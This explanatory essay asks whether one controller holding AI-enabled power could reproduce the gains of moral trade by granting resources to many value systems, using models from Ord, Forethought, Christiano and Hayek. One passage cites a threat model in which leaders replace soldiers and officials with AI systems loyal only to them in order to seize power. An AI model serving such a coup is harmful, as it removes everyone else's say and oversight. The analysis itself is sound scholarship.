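# Whether a single controller could recover the gains of moral trade by choosing pluralism

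## What is moral trade, and why might it be lost under a single controller?

Moral trade is an exchange between people who disagree about what matters, which each of them thinks makes the world better. Toby Ord introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015), using everyday examples such as diets and donations. Some philosophers who work on the long-run consequences of AI expect deep moral disagreement to outlast almost any advance in technology, and they see moral trade as the most likely way for people to do well despite it. They also worry that advanced AI could let one person or a handful of people take all the power, leaving nobody to trade with. A natural reply is that whoever held that power could get the same result without bargaining, by dividing resources among people with different values.

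Ord's main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of what animals suffer in the meat industry, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities. He eats meat most of the time, since it is a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Neither changes the other's moral views, but they agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty and he will become a vegetarian. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals by giving a modest sum.

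Ord defines moral trade as "Trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." This excludes a case where one charity swaps a car for another charity's help with a website. Both may think the swap makes the world better, but their different needs made it possible, so it is ordinary trade. The definition does include trade between people with directly opposed views. Ord imagines two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000, one to a campaign for gun rights and the other to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both people do better to send the money to Oxfam, which they both like.

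Ord shows what free agreement can reach by scoring every option open to two people twice, once by each person's moral view, and plotting the pairs of scores on a graph. One point is the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. Free traders will settle only on points that both prefer to the default, because either can refuse anything worse. Paul can go back to eating meat, and Victoria can stop paying. If one of them could dictate what both do, that person could choose any point on the graph, including points that are far worse than the default by the other's moral view.

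A *value system* is a set of aims by which a person or group ranks possible futures. Victoria's ranks a large cut in animal suffering above an equally costly cut in poverty. Trade guarantees an improvement only by the value systems of the people who trade. Ord notes that outsiders may think the result worse, and that if there is a correct morality that nobody holds, a trade could make things worse by that standard too. He thinks such losses are unlikely to outweigh the gains.

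Moral trade is also always second-best to agreement. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, contrasts it with trade in berries. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that her neighbour prefers raspberries, since that leaves more blueberries for her, but a vegetarian would rather her neighbour agreed with her about meat, even after the two of them had made every deal available. People still seem willing to trade. Pelc ran two survey experiments on about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and large majorities were open to moral trades even over party politics and reproductive rights, though people with stronger views were less willing. (The paper is an early draft, and people who accept a trade in a survey may not make or keep one in practice.) Still, if people trade because they can't have agreement, somebody who can act without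 anyone's agreement has much less use for trade.

### The case against concentrated power

The argument connecting moral trade to AI comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from a premise they defend elsewhere, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value the future could have. A civilisation could be rich, healthy and free and still miss most of that value, for instance by getting the treatment of digital minds wrong.

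Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that people would find that narrow range by all coming to share the right moral view. People today agree that health and wealth are valuable largely because these serve almost any aim, and they may stop agreeing once technology lets each group pursue its final aims directly. For example, a life shaped for maximum pleasure might end up as undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which is a poor result for someone who thinks satisfied preferences make a life good. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien, and people may learn them without acting on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people would reach exactly the same view through reflection.

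Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected convergence. They say that on this view even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a near-best future, because the dictator would work out what is good, come to want it, and do it. There would then be little need for moral trade, so the rest of the argument is for people who doubt convergence.

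Suppose only a minority reaches the right view and cares enough to act on it. The Forethought essay allows for a minority as small as perhaps one in a million, with people weighted by the power they hold. The minority could still get much of what it wants through trade if other people want different things. In the essay's example, most people have common-sense ideals, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who rank futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and makes it a very good place by ordinary standards, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get a future close to the best they could have had.

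The example works because of how the two groups value resources. The utilitarians have *linear values*, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them, so two galaxies of happy people are twice as good as one. Linear values need not be moral, since someone who just wants to collect as many galaxies as possible has them too. The majority has *satiable values*, which a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. Moorhouse, answering readers in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, describes a person with such values, who wants only that their own surroundings be as they like them and that the rest of the universe contain nothing morally repugnant. If everybody has linear values, there is much less to gain from moral trade.

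*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the case for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, MacAskill calls trade and compromise the most likely way to get close to the best future. He guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will have an expected value of 5 to 10 percent of what it could have, and says the arguments in the essay raised his estimate from below 1 percent. The guess excludes futures with suffering on a vast scale and is not based on a calculation, but it shows how much of his optimism depends on trade.

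AI comes into this argument on both sides. Ord thought that the main practical obstacle to moral trade was trust, and he split it in two. Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to supply unbreakable contracts, very low transaction costs and tireless delegates that search for deals. That would go a long way towards solving the problem of broken promises. (It is less clear that a contract, however strong, could establish what Paul would have done without one.)

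But the same technology could remove the traders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy, because leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. A *single controller* is a person or small group that can use advanced AI to impose its decisions on everyone else. An example would be a president whose army and police consist of machines that obey nobody else. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentration of power among the things that could prevent trade from leading to a mostly great future. They argue that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view, and so the less likely that trade and compromise produce such a future.

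Spreading power out wouldn't guarantee the gains of moral trade either. A majority could ban what a minority values most. MacAskill's analogy is the prohibition of MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on the best goods money can buy. Groups that can make binding offers can also use binding threats to extort others. So it is fairer to compare a single controller with trade that includes bans and extortion than with a frictionless market.

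### Missing values and missing partners

The claim about concentrated power combines two losses that can occur separately: the people who decide may lack the right values, and they may have nobody to trade with. A junta of ten people with ten different misguided ideologies could trade among themselves, but the right values would still be missing. A lone ruler with excellent values would have no trading partners, but this would be no loss by the standard of those values, since the ruler could simply do what is best. It would be a loss by everyone else's standards, and also for an observer who isn't sure whose values are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that such an observer should care how much most moral views gain.

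In the forum discussion below MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, a commenter called OscarD corrected their argument about missing values. If the people in power are a random draw from the population, a smaller group is more likely to contain nobody with the right view, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people who have it. The average proportion stays the same, and only the variance goes up. Higher variance is bad in expectation if value is a concave function of the share of power held by people with the right view, meaning that each further bit of power adds less than the one before. Trade is a reason to expect this shape, because a minority can trade for the things that matter most to it and that others mind least giving up. OscarD wrote that giving these people 10 percent of power is then less than ten times as good as giving them 1 percent. MacAskill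 replied that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had meant to make.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that 1 percent of people have good values, that rulers are drawn at random and hold equal power, and that the best possible future has a value of 1. For the concave case, suppose that value is the square root of the share of power held by people with good values. This function is arbitrary but easy to compute.

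| Number of people in power | Chance that none has good values | Expected value if value equals the share | Expected value if value is the square root of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | near 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Concentrating power doesn't change the expected value if value is proportional, but with the square root, going from a very large group to one ruler cuts it by nine-tenths. The ruler is also unlikely to be drawn at random. The commenter adds that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which would lower the bottom row further.

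Moorhouse also gave a reason against having many actors. Moral views on which good things have diminishing value tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and more actors might mean more people producing bad things as well as good ones. But he suggested that the case for many actors may not depend on diminishing value. With few actors there are fewer possible trades, so each may be less able to multiply what it could achieve alone, even on views that value good things linearly. He said he hadn't thought this through.

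The bottom row of the table also gives a value of zero to every case in which the ruler lacks good values, which assumes that such a ruler would leave people with good values nothing. If the ruler instead always gave those people 1 percent of all resources, and they could do as much with it as a trading minority could, the expected value would rise to about 0.11, slightly above the top row. So the case against a single controller depends heavily on what the controller does with its power, which can't be determined from the figures alone.

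Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has made a related objection to MacAskill's claim that intense concentration of power would remove some of the mechanisms behind moral progress, such as people having to defend their views in public. Dai thinks AI-optimised persuasion would probably wreck those mechanisms even if power stayed dispersed. He adds that a ruler wise enough to care about their own moral progress could deliberately set up new institutions to support it, with AI's help. Dai accepts that decentralisation and competition seem to have served moral progress better in the past, but doubts that this must hold in future.

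That reply depends mostly on the ruler being wise, and Dai doesn't claim that rulers usually would be. It also addresses missing values much more than missing partners, since institutions for reflection might improve what a controller wants but wouldn't by themselves give anybody else something to exchange. (Dai's separate complaint about trade was that MacAskill had ignored acausal trade, a form of cooperation between parties who cannot communicate.) Still, if a controller can build a substitute for public argument, perhaps it can also build one for trade, by giving out shares. A *share* is an amount of resources assigned to a person, group or value system to use as it sees fit, such as a star system run by a religious community.

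Resources could come to be divided among many parties in two ways, and the initial division might be identical in both. *Bargained pluralism* is a division that results from several parties having the power to withhold agreement, as when three states with comparable arsenals settle which of them gets which galaxies. *Granted pluralism* is a division that a controller chooses and could have refused, as when a ruler who could keep every galaxy leaves the Earth to the environmentalists.

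Whether pluralism granted by a single controller can replace moral trade depends on three questions. First, can it reproduce the gains when nobody has bargained and the controller has to find out what each party would have traded for what? Second, would the controller choose it? Pelc points out that people with moral convictions would rather have agreement than trade, and a single controller doesn't need anyone's consent. Third, would it last if the controller or a successor can take back every share?

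## Where do the gains come from, and how large could they be?

Ord compares moral trade to two children who swap packed lunches because each would rather eat the other's. Some of the gains available over the long-run future come from similarly simple differences, such as wanting different places. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, expect these differences to survive in a technologically mature civilisation. Some groups may want star systems with rocky planets they can live on, and others may want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some may care far more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, while others don't mind where their resources are.

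The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that humanity could colonise about 4 billion galaxies. If these are roughly alike, the total utilitarians in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example give up only about one part in 4 billion of what they could have had by leaving the Milky Way to the majority. The swap doubles what they get if they originally owned half of every galaxy, and multiplies it by almost a million if they owned a millionth. The majority gains much less, because its original share already contained nearly everything it wanted. It should still accept, since an extra slice of the Milky Way is worth more to it than distant galaxies it has no use for.

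Differences in how much groups discount the future create similar gains. Suppose an impatient group values a star system in a thousand years at a hundredth of a star system today, and a patient group values the two equally. The patient group gives up one system now in return for ten in a thousand years. Each group gets ten times as much as it gives up by its own values, because the ten future systems are worth only a tenth of a present system to the impatient group. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who don't discount the future could gain control of it much faster by trading than by saving.

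Attitudes to risk matter if some risks never go away. Even a very advanced civilisation might be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Someone with linear values should swap one certain galaxy for a one-in-ten chance of twenty, and someone whom one galaxy would satisfy should gladly take the other side. (Trades that depend on the parties expecting different things may become rarer, since everyone will have superintelligent advice.)

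Other deals work only while the outcome is uncertain, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out. Suppose two groups have even chances of ending up in control, and each could do nearly everything it wants with a tenth of all resources. If each promises to leave the other a tenth, both raise their chance of a future they like from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. Once one group has won, it has no selfish reason to make that promise.

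### Hybrid goods

So far each resource has gone to whoever wanted it more, but sometimes two groups can use the same resource. A *hybrid good* is something that scores high on two or more value systems. Two value systems are *resource-compatible* if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is a society shared by hedonists, who care about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. If everyone in it is very blissful and very wise, neither group loses much by sharing.

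People with similar values may be worse trading partners than people with dissimilar values. Suppose two people both think worship is what matters, but they worship different gods. If neither god accepts joint worship, they can't create a hybrid that satisfies both. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist.

For two parties with linear values and equal shares, hybrid goods can at most double what each gets. Suppose each owns one galaxy. Without a deal, each gets one galaxy's worth of value from its own galaxy and nothing from the other's. With a perfect hybrid, each gets full value from both galaxies, or two galaxies' worth. A hybrid that scores 60 percent on both value systems gives each party 1.2 galaxies' worth, and one that scores below 50 percent on both leaves both parties worse off than without a deal. A hundredfold gain would take a hundred parties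 and a good that was nearly the best possible on all hundred value systems. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) doubts that such a good usually exists.

When shares are unequal, the maximum gain is larger for parties that own less. A party that owns a tenth of everything could gain up to tenfold, while a party that owns nine-tenths could gain only about 11 percent. A controller who owns everything can't gain at all by its own values, so any case for building hybrids must rest on how they benefit other people.

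### Moral public goods

A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Examples include the relief of distant poverty and an end to factory farming. In *Moral public goods* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values giving a coin away only a hundredth as much as keeping it.

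A tax changes the sum. If every noble has to give a coin, each loses one coin and sees a thousand go to the peasants, which by his lights is worth ten times what he paid. All the nobles would vote for the tax although none would give voluntarily, and they would go on favouring higher taxes until the two classes had about equal total incomes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did. (Christiano was arguing against a book by Friedman's son David, who thought private donors would feed the hungry without any help from politicians.)

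Forethought applies this to space. In its example, a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill it with simulations of themselves ("self-sims"), which nobody else values, or with "consensium", which is whatever best satisfies the values they all share. Each person values self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium, so without an agreement everyone makes self-sims. If they all agree to make only consensium, each person gives up one galaxy of self-sims and benefits from a million galaxies of consensium, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own lights. These gains are available even if everyone's values are linear, although linear values leave little room for hybrid goods.

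A fuller model adds "basics" such as food and shelter, which people want badly but only up to a point. Person *i* has the utility function

u_i = √x_i + 0.025 y_i + (5 × 10⁻¹²) g

where x_i is what that person spends on basics, y_i is what they spend on self-sims, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. Total wealth is $100 trillion, there are 10 billion people, and every good costs $1 a unit. Forethought compares three arrangements. The last column below follows from the formula.

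| Who owns the $100 trillion | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium | Utility of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | $400 | all the rest | $0 | about 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

A lone decision-maker buys basics first, because the utility from basics is the square root of the amount spent, which rises steeply at first. After x dollars have gone to basics, one more dollar adds 1/(2√x) to utility, which falls to 0.025 at x = $400. A dollar of self-sims always adds 0.025, so all further money goes to self-sims. A dollar of consensium adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so the decision-maker never buys any. With equal division, each person has $10,000 and makes the same choice, spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

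With coordination, each person spends a dollar on consensium only if everyone else does too. Each person's dollar then brings about $10 billion of spending, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to their utility. That is twice what a dollar of self-sims adds, so nobody buys self-sims any more. People also switch from basics sooner, because the utility of another dollar of basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05 when x is $100. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and the other $9,900 on consensium.

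Dividing the wealth does not by itself produce any consensium, as the zeros in the first two rows of the table show. Coordination raises consensium's share of spending from zero to 99 percent, but it doesn't quite double each owner's utility. The gain is therefore much larger for someone who cares only about consensium than for the typical owner, who gives up a lot of self-sims to get it.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) gives the general condition. Each of N people has the utility function u_i = x_i + m·y, where x_i is spending on that person's own good, y is total spending on the shared good, and m is how much they value the shared good relative to their own. A dollar spent on one's own good adds 1 to one's utility, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds N × m if everyone matches it. So people will fund the shared good only if N is at least 1/m, and N × m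 is also roughly the size of the gain. That product is a thousand in the example with a million galaxies but only two in the table, where 10 billion people each value self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium.

The number of people needed therefore depends on m, which nobody knows. The article on moral public goods calls ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. In the later piece, the author guesses m lies between one in a million and one, with each factor of ten equally likely, so adding people helps up to about a million people. He or she doubts m could be much smaller, partly because a preference that weak is hard to tell from no preference.

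The author's other reason is that people who barely care about a universal good can often find a better deal in a smaller group. A nationalist might value the good of the nation at a hundredth of their own self-sims and consensium at a ten-thousandth. A deal with a billion fellow nationalists would be worth 10 million to them, while a deal with all 10 billion people on consensium would be worth only 1 million, so they would fund the nation.

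Wide coordination doesn't guarantee that people will pursue the most widely shared good, or that this good is worth pursuing. Forethought mentions that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves that its writers would consider worthless. A group that pools its resources for a shared aim also gives extortionists a larger target, because they can threaten that aim. The writers think most people's values aren't directly opposed and that the gains should outweigh such losses. In their model, as long as everyone cares a little about the shared good, what that good turns out to be matters much more than how selfish people are.

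### If preferences have a different shape

The model assumes that people value both self-sims and consensium linearly. Forethought's main reason is that people will be rich enough to quickly satisfy any preferences with diminishing returns, and will then spend the rest on whatever linear preferences they have. People without linear preferences may also trade away most of what they own, for instance by swapping uncertain distant resources for safe ones near Earth. But Forethought is very unsure what people will want after such a change, and the comparison between one owner and many depends on what they want.

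Suppose both kinds of good have diminishing returns, so that u_i = x_i^a + k·g^b with a and b between 0 and 1. One dictator now spends more on the shared good than many owners who can't coordinate, because a modest outlay nearly satisfies the dictator's private wants, while a population of N people has N sets of private wants to meet first. Owners who coordinate spend the most, because matching makes the shared good N times cheaper for each of them.

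If the value of both goods grows with the square root of spending, the ratio of shared to private spending is k²/N for uncoordinated owners, k² for a dictator and k²N for coordinated owners. If k is 0.1 and there are 10,000 people, uncoordinated owners spend about a millionth of their wealth on the shared good, the dictator spends about 1 percent, and coordinated owners spend about 99 percent. So dividing up the dictator's wealth would greatly reduce spending on the shared good if the new owners failed to coordinate.

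In a second case, people devote a fixed fraction of their budget to shared goods whatever the price, so neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth makes any difference. This fits how people give today. Donors who learn that some charities are far more effective than they thought rarely start giving a much larger share of their income. Forethought shows that the same pattern can come from bargaining within one person, between a part that cares only about private goods and a part that cares only about shared ones.

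The dictator can also fund the shared good most. This happens if private wants stop at one unit, so that u_i = min(1, x_i) + k·g, with k between 0 and 1, and N × k is less than 1. The dictator spends one unit on private wants and everything else on the shared good. For N coordinated owners, a unit of shared spending matched by every other owner is worth less to each person than an unmet private want, so they first spend N units on themselves. With 2,000 units in total and 1,000 people, the dictator gives 1,999 units to the shared good and the coordinated owners give 1,000. With a billion units, both give nearly everything. The dictator's advantage is therefore small when resources are vast compared with anyone's needs, as Forethought expects them to be.

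### How many powerholders?

*The value of moral diversity* is about how many people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future. Its first model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct aim. "Rivals" also have linear values but want something incompatible, such as untouched space or endless copies of themselves. "Easygoers" have satiable values and care mostly about places near home. In an auction of space, easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap distant ones. The value of the future is the fraction of bodhisattvas among the bodhisattvas and rivals.

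Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population and q the proportion of rivals. With enough powerholders, both types are present and the expected value is p/(p + q). With too few, there may be neither, and the future then has no value in the model. The expected value for N powerholders is therefore p/(p + q) multiplied by the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival. Adding powerholders raises that chance until it is close to 1, after which adding more only makes the result less variable.

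The author then adds "destroyers", any one of whom brings the total value to zero, for example by triggering a vacuum collapse that wipes out everything in its path. The table shows the results for one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, as in the author's example, and for an illustrative one destroyer per 100,000.

| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
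|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | near 0 |

Nobody knows the real rates. The author thinks a bodhisattva needs a strong commitment to doing good (0.1 to 50 percent of people), the right way of reflecting (10 to 50 percent of those) and the right starting intuitions (1 to 100 percent of those). Multiplying these gives between one person in four and one in a million. If rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, adding powerholders helps until there are roughly 100,000 to a million of them. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas achieve little, and most of the hope lies in moral public goods instead. The author guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, which lowers the best number of powerholders to about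 10,000.

Combining the models, the author estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. Going from a million to a billion adds almost nothing in these models. On this view, a coup by a small group is much worse than a rise in inequality that still leaves millions of people with real power.

Those figures are too uncertain to rely on. The author says they are very sensitive to parameters that are hard to estimate. The author also assumes that the correct morality is linear, although diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of most ways of getting it, and the sort of people who tend to get it. For these reasons, the author's best guess is higher than the range. The author also thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, since others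 would see the danger and insist on safeguards before letting that person leave the solar system.

In the models, powerholders also differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people do. A hundred people who seized power together would probably come from the same laboratory or government and share much of their outlook. Treating them as a hundred random draws from humanity could greatly overstate the range of their values.

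### Which gains need many owners?

Most of these gains require only that the decision take many value systems into account. If one group gets the Milky Way and another gets everything else, each does as well under a controller's decree as under a negotiated deal. The same is true of giving impatient groups their resources early, giving cautious groups the safe resources, and building a society that is both blissful and wise. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* even argues that moral trades are easier within one agent that is unsure about morality than between two agents who have to coordinate.

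The bodhisattva model belongs here too, because its value depends on whose aims govern the distant galaxies, not on how those aims came to govern them. A controller who assigned those galaxies in proportion to the number of people with each linear value system would also reach p/(p + q). The controller could also avoid much of the destroyer problem by giving every value system some weight without giving anyone the means to destroy a galaxy.

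Other gains need several parties with power of their own. Two groups can insure each other against defeat only while either could still lose, so a controller who has already won cannot make that deal. Argument among equals also needs more than one powerholder, though Forethought expects most of its benefit to come from the first 10 to 100.

Moral public goods are harder to classify. A controller who added up the utilities of all 10 billion people in Forethought's model would make the same choice as the owners do when they coordinate. A dollar of consensium is worth 5 × 10⁻¹² to each person, or 0.05 in total, compared with 0.025 for a dollar of one person's self-sims. The controller could order the spending, whereas the owners would probably need taxes to stop each of them from leaving the others to pay.

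But the controller lacks the owners' reason for choosing this. Each owner gives up self-sims because 10 billion people are doing the same. A controller with the same preferences who owns everything has nobody to match its spending, unless it takes its own choice as evidence of what similar decision-makers elsewhere in the universe will do. Otherwise, it would lose 5 billion times as much as it gained from each dollar it moved from self-sims to consensium.

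## Could a controller work out the result of trade without letting anyone trade?

Suppose a controller wants other people to have what they would have got by trading with one another. If nobody makes or refuses offers, the controller has to calculate the result, and a small example shows what that involves.

Two people, Ana and Ben, want to use 100 galaxies near Earth and 100 far away. Ana values a near galaxy at 10 and a far one at 1. Ben values a near galaxy at 1 and a far one at 2. If each gets half of each kind, Ana's share is worth 550 to her (50 × 10 + 50 × 1) and Ben's is worth 150 to him (50 × 1 + 50 × 2). A controller who knows their values can give Ana all the near galaxies and Ben all the far ones. Ana's share is then worth 1,000 to her and Ben's is worth 200 to him, so both do better than with the even split without having traded.

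Economists call a division *Pareto efficient* if no other division would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The controller's division passes this test, unlike the even split. But the test is weak, because giving all 200 galaxies to Ben also passes, since Ana could then gain only at his expense. The controller could also pass by keeping everything, if it had a use for it all. Besides efficiency, trade guarantees that each party does at least as well as it would have without a deal.

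One way to find efficient divisions is to give each person's values a weight, add up the weighted totals and choose the division with the highest sum. The table shows what happens if Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's varies.

| Ben's weight | Near galaxies go to | Far galaxies go to | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Ana | Ana | 1,100 | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 10 | Ana | Ben | 1,000 | 200 |
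| Above 10 | Ben | Ben | 0 | 300 |

If Ben's weight is exactly 10, a near galaxy adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it, so the controller can divide the near galaxies however it likes. If Ana gets 60 of them, for example, she ends up with 600 and Ben with 240. The arithmetic doesn't determine what the weights should be.

The best-known argument for adding up utilities in this way comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem, as Mongin (1994) states it, assumes that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed. It assumes that a social planner does the same, and that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. The planner's utility must then be

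u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the individuals' utilities and the a's and b are constants. The reason is roughly that a coin flip between two outcomes gives each person the average of two utilities, and gives the planner the average of two as well. A weighted sum is the kind of function that turns averages into averages. (These assumptions allow zero or even negative weights. To get positive ones, the planner must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else minds.)

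The theorem doesn't specify what the utilities measure. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 20, he makes the same choices, but with equal weights he now gets every galaxy. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that Harsanyi's utilities may have nothing to do with wellbeing. The economist Amartya Sen thought the theorem had little relevance to social ethics. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem by starting from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk. They argue that if this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, his weighted sum is a weighted version of the utilitarian one.

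This dispute matters less to a controller who only wants to avoid waste. Ana would give up ten far galaxies for a near one, and Ben would give up two near galaxies for a far one. From those ratios alone, the controller can tell that it is wasteful for Ben to have near galaxies while Ana has far ones. The controller needs scales and weights only to decide who does better among the efficient divisions, which is a question of fairness.

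### Finding out what people value

Ben has a reason to lie. If he says that a near galaxy is worth 11 to him, and the controller believes him and uses equal weights, he gets everything. By his real values that is worth 300 instead of 200, and Ana gets nothing unless she tells a bigger lie.

The controller could limit the damage by promising Ana and Ben each at least the value of an even split. Ana would then keep 55 near galaxies, worth 550 to her, and Ben, by lying, would get the other 45 and all the far ones, worth 245 to him. Ben would still gain by lying, but Ana would lose only what she would have gained from the deal.

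Another remedy is to give each person 100 points to spread over the kinds of galaxy, and to assign each kind to whoever puts more points on it. If both are honest, Ana puts about 91 points on near galaxies and 9 on far ones, and Ben puts 33 and 67. To win the near galaxies, Ben would have to put more than 91 points on them, and he would then lose the far ones, which he prefers. Lying doesn't help here, but it can when there is a third kind of galaxy. Suppose Ana's honest points for near, middle and far galaxies are 60, 30 and 10, and Ben's are 20, 40 and 40. If Ana guesses Ben's points, she can claim 35, 41 and 24 and win the middle galaxies as well as the near ones.

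Economists who study *mechanism design*, the design of rules for people with private information, have a more general remedy. The controller charges each person the amount everyone else loses because of their claim. Ben would have to pay 10 for each near galaxy he took from Ana, which is worth only 1 to him, so he has no reason to exaggerate. But this requires a currency that both of them value at a steady rate, which is hard to find when the controller is dividing up nearly everything. The controller also generally can't return all the payments without giving people a new reason to lie.

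Bargaining has the same problem. Sometimes a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and nobody can be sure in advance that the buyer's is higher. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can then meet four conditions at once: the two trade exactly when the buyer's valuation is higher, both have a reason to be honest, both are willing to take part, and no subsidy is needed. Unlike the traders, a controller can make people take part. If they don't have to be willing, some rules do meet the other three conditions on average, provided that people's values are statistically independent and money is available. So a controller might sometimes do better than free traders when both have imperfect information.

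*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) considers a machine that serves several owners and lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve. One of Critch's worries is that an owner will try to get a higher weight by exaggerating how well she could do without the deal. People under a single controller have no such alternative to exaggerate, but they still have good reason to exaggerate what they want.

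Even honest people might not be able to tell the controller everything it needs. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever has all the information needed to plan an economy. If a planner did have it, only a problem of logic would remain. Much of this information is what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is making a half-empty journey or which shop has spare stock. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the planner. Hayek was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought that a well-informed planning board could run an economy efficiently. He concluded that decisions should be left to the people who have the knowledge.

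Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this conclusion in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that people elsewhere can use, and it lets one decision-maker process far more data. Even in the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. A retailer with detailed sales records may now know a customer's taste in ice cream better than the shopkeeper does.

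Their model compares central ownership with ownership by N local managers. Headquarters can process K of the managers' assets. A number λ measures how much more productive investment becomes when headquarters coordinates an asset with others, and α measures how much of an investment's ordinary return a manager can get alone. If local knowledge can't move, local ownership does better, as Hayek thought. If it can move and the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to do better when

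λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In the model, with 100 managers and α at 0.5, central control is justified only if λ is above about 15 when headquarters can process ten assets. If headquarters can process all 100, λ only has to be above about 1.5. More processing power therefore makes central control much easier to justify, even if the benefits of coordination stay the same.

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's reply to their chapter, argues that AI could have the opposite effect. Much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters, so a café owner who can get it from good AI might no longer need the franchise. AI could also let one person do the work of whole departments, and it may spread as widely as computers and phones did. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will produce a single controller, but they matter less once one exists, because it could keep the strongest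 systems to itself. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about planned economies.

The model is also hard to apply to moral trade because its parties divide one total output, which they all want to be larger. Ana and Ben disagree about what to count as output, so the controller needs to know their values as well as the facts about each galaxy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that human preferences, especially unusual ones, may always be hard for machines to learn perfectly, and that machines do worst on rare cases with little data. Gains from moral trade often come from people with unusual values, and there is no data on how people choose between galaxies because no one has yet had to.

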